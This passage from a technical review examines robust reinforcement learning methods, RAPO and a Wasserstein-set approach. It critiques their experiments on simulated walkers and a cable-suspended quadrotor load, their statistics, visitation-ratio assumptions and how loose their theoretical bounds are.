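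The paper presents its updates as optimising robust advantages under an approximation of worst-case visits, but the algorithm takes its states from nominal rollouts (step 1). The stated error bound compares true worst-case visits with the approximate ones, not with the nominal visits that the updates use. Two of its terms, $\sqrt\epsilon$ and $\sqrt\kappa$ for the two KL limits, don't shrink with more data.

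The main tests used four simulated walkers (Walker2d, Ant, HalfCheetah and Hopper). The experimenters scaled mass, inertia, friction or torque from 0.5 to 1.5 times its nominal value and counted 0.8 to 1.2 as the familiar range. On Walker2d they ran five seeds per setting. The baselines were PPO, PPO with randomised physics, RARL (which trains an opponent to disturb the robot) and EPOpt (which trains on the worst share of runs). RAPO stayed close to PPO in the familiar range and did much better outside it, where PPO's returns collapsed. The paper calls RAPO's loss of nominal return "minor" but shows these returns only as curves, without numbers. Friction scales above 1 made no difference to any method, so that half of the friction range does not test robustness.

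In a second task, a quadrotor moves a load on a cable along a set path. In the shifted test, the load weighs 0.5 kg on a 1 m cable, twice the maximum of the familiar range, and the random forces are up to twice as large.

| Method | Crashes, shifted | Error, shifted (cm) | Error, familiar (cm) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAPO | 0% | 9.4 | 7.6 |
| EPOpt | 16% | 13.9 | 9.1 |
| PPO, randomised physics | 12% | 14.6 | 7.8 |
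| RARL | 25% | 15.2 | 8.4 |
| PPO | 40% | 18.2 | 7.5 |

RAPO gives up only 0.1 cm against PPO under familiar dynamics and halves the error under shifted ones. The errors leave out crashed runs, which if anything flatters the other methods. The crash rates are weaker evidence. The paper bases them on 20 episodes, and no crashes in 20 is compatible with a true rate of up to 14%. (Rates of 12% and 16% aren't even possible with 20 episodes, so some averaging must be involved.)

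Removing either AdvNet or the reweighting of simulators made the walkers less robust, and removing both made them least robust. It's not obvious why AdvNet should help, since the variant without it finds the multiplier by a short numerical search and the full method also uses a numerical search to correct AdvNet's prediction. Coverage by the ensemble also matters. Using 16 simulators instead of 4 raised the normalised return from 0.50 to 0.62 on Ant and from 0.72 to 0.78 on Hopper.

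### Smoothness in place of a ratio

Huang and colleagues cover total-variation, KL and chi-squared sets in continuous problems and add *Wasserstein* sets, which limit the average distance that probability has to move. In a deterministic simulator, making a robot slightly heavier lands it in slightly different states, which is a small change in Wasserstein distance but an infinite KL divergence.

The method fits a generative model once, to offline nominal transitions. In each round, the critic takes states and actions from fresh nominal rollouts, draws next states from the model and applies the dual formula. The actor is a second generative model, whose actions are mixed with some uniformly random ones.

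They assume that from every state and action, the density of the next state under the nominal model is at least $p_->0$ everywhere. The analogous condition for finitely many states would bound the visitation ratio, but this one doesn't in a continuous space, because a total-variation adversary can move probability onto a single point, which nominal rollouts visit with probability zero. A second assumption is that the offline data cover the policies' visits under the nominal model, and Huang and colleagues point out that this does not constrain the adversary.

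The proof relies on smoothness instead. If an error function with bounded slope reaches height $h$ somewhere, it is also large over a surrounding region of volume proportional to $h^{k}$ in $k$ dimensions. This region adds about $h^{k+2}$ to the average squared error, so an average squared error of $e$ limits the largest squared error to order $e^{2/(k+2)}$. Whichever transition kernel determines the state visits, the average squared error cannot exceed this maximum. The bound is much weaker in high dimensions. Ignoring constants, an average squared error of one millionth guarantees a maximum of 0.001 for $k=2$ but only 0.23 for $k=17$.

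Their guarantee covers the robust return of the last policy. With suitable amounts of other data, the shortfall in that return is of order $n^{-2/((d+2)(d+3))}$, up to logarithms, where $n$ is the number of critic samples per round and $d$ is the combined dimension of states and actions. For KL sets, the amount of other data must grow exponentially in a power of $n$. They leave numerical tests for future work.

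### Assumed and measured ratios

The RAPO experiments report returns, tracking errors and crashes but no visitation ratio, and the gridworld comparison reports paths. RAPO's closest substitute is a set of heat maps of estimated value at each physics scale, which the paper interprets as evidence that training leaves no blind spots. To make them, the experimenters took states from the training data, simulated a single step with the altered physics and used the critic to estimate the value of the resulting state. The heat maps don't show where a heavier robot ends up after a hundred steps, or whether the critic is accurate there.

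We can compute the ratio exactly in the gridworld. If a policy never leaves the short path in training but sometimes slips onto a neighbouring square in the test, the ratio at that square is infinite. If it strays there with probability 0.001 in training and 0.1 in the test, the ratio is about 100.

For robots, one can only estimate the ratio, and it is easier to show that the ratio is large than to rule this out. Suppose a heavy robot spends 1% of its time in a region that never appears among 100,000 independent states of the nominal robot. The nominal robot then probably spends less than 0.003% of its time there, so the ratio is probably above 330. Putting an upper limit on the ratio would require nominal data from that region. Even a good estimate would apply to only one policy and one kernel, whereas $C$ and $C_{vr}$ take the largest value over all policies.

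### Are the bounds too loose to use?

This theory seems unusable for setting a step size in a large problem. RAPO's bound on the gap between nominal and robust value is $\gamma\sqrt{2\epsilon}/(1-\gamma)^2$. For the machine with a KL radius of 0.169, the bound is 52, while the actual gap is 0.81 and no value exceeds 10. In the standard version of Walker2d, which has 17 state variables and 6 action variables, halving the error at the rate of Huang and colleagues would take $2^{325}$ times as many samples.

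The usual defence of a loose bound is that it shows which quantity to control, even if its constants are useless. This approach worked for ordinary trust-region methods. Schulman and coauthors, who introduced trust-region policy optimisation in 2015, found that the theoretical penalty would make steps very small, so they replaced it with a limit on the average KL divergence between successive policies and chose the limit by experiment.

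The reply is less convincing in the robust case, because policy change is only one of the two quantities in the bound. Tuning the KL limit does not affect the term with $\delta$. But the theory does show what a limit on nominal visits misses, which suggests also measuring policy change on rollouts from other plausible kernels. This check would be easy to add. In the hub example, a few runs through B would have exposed the bad update.
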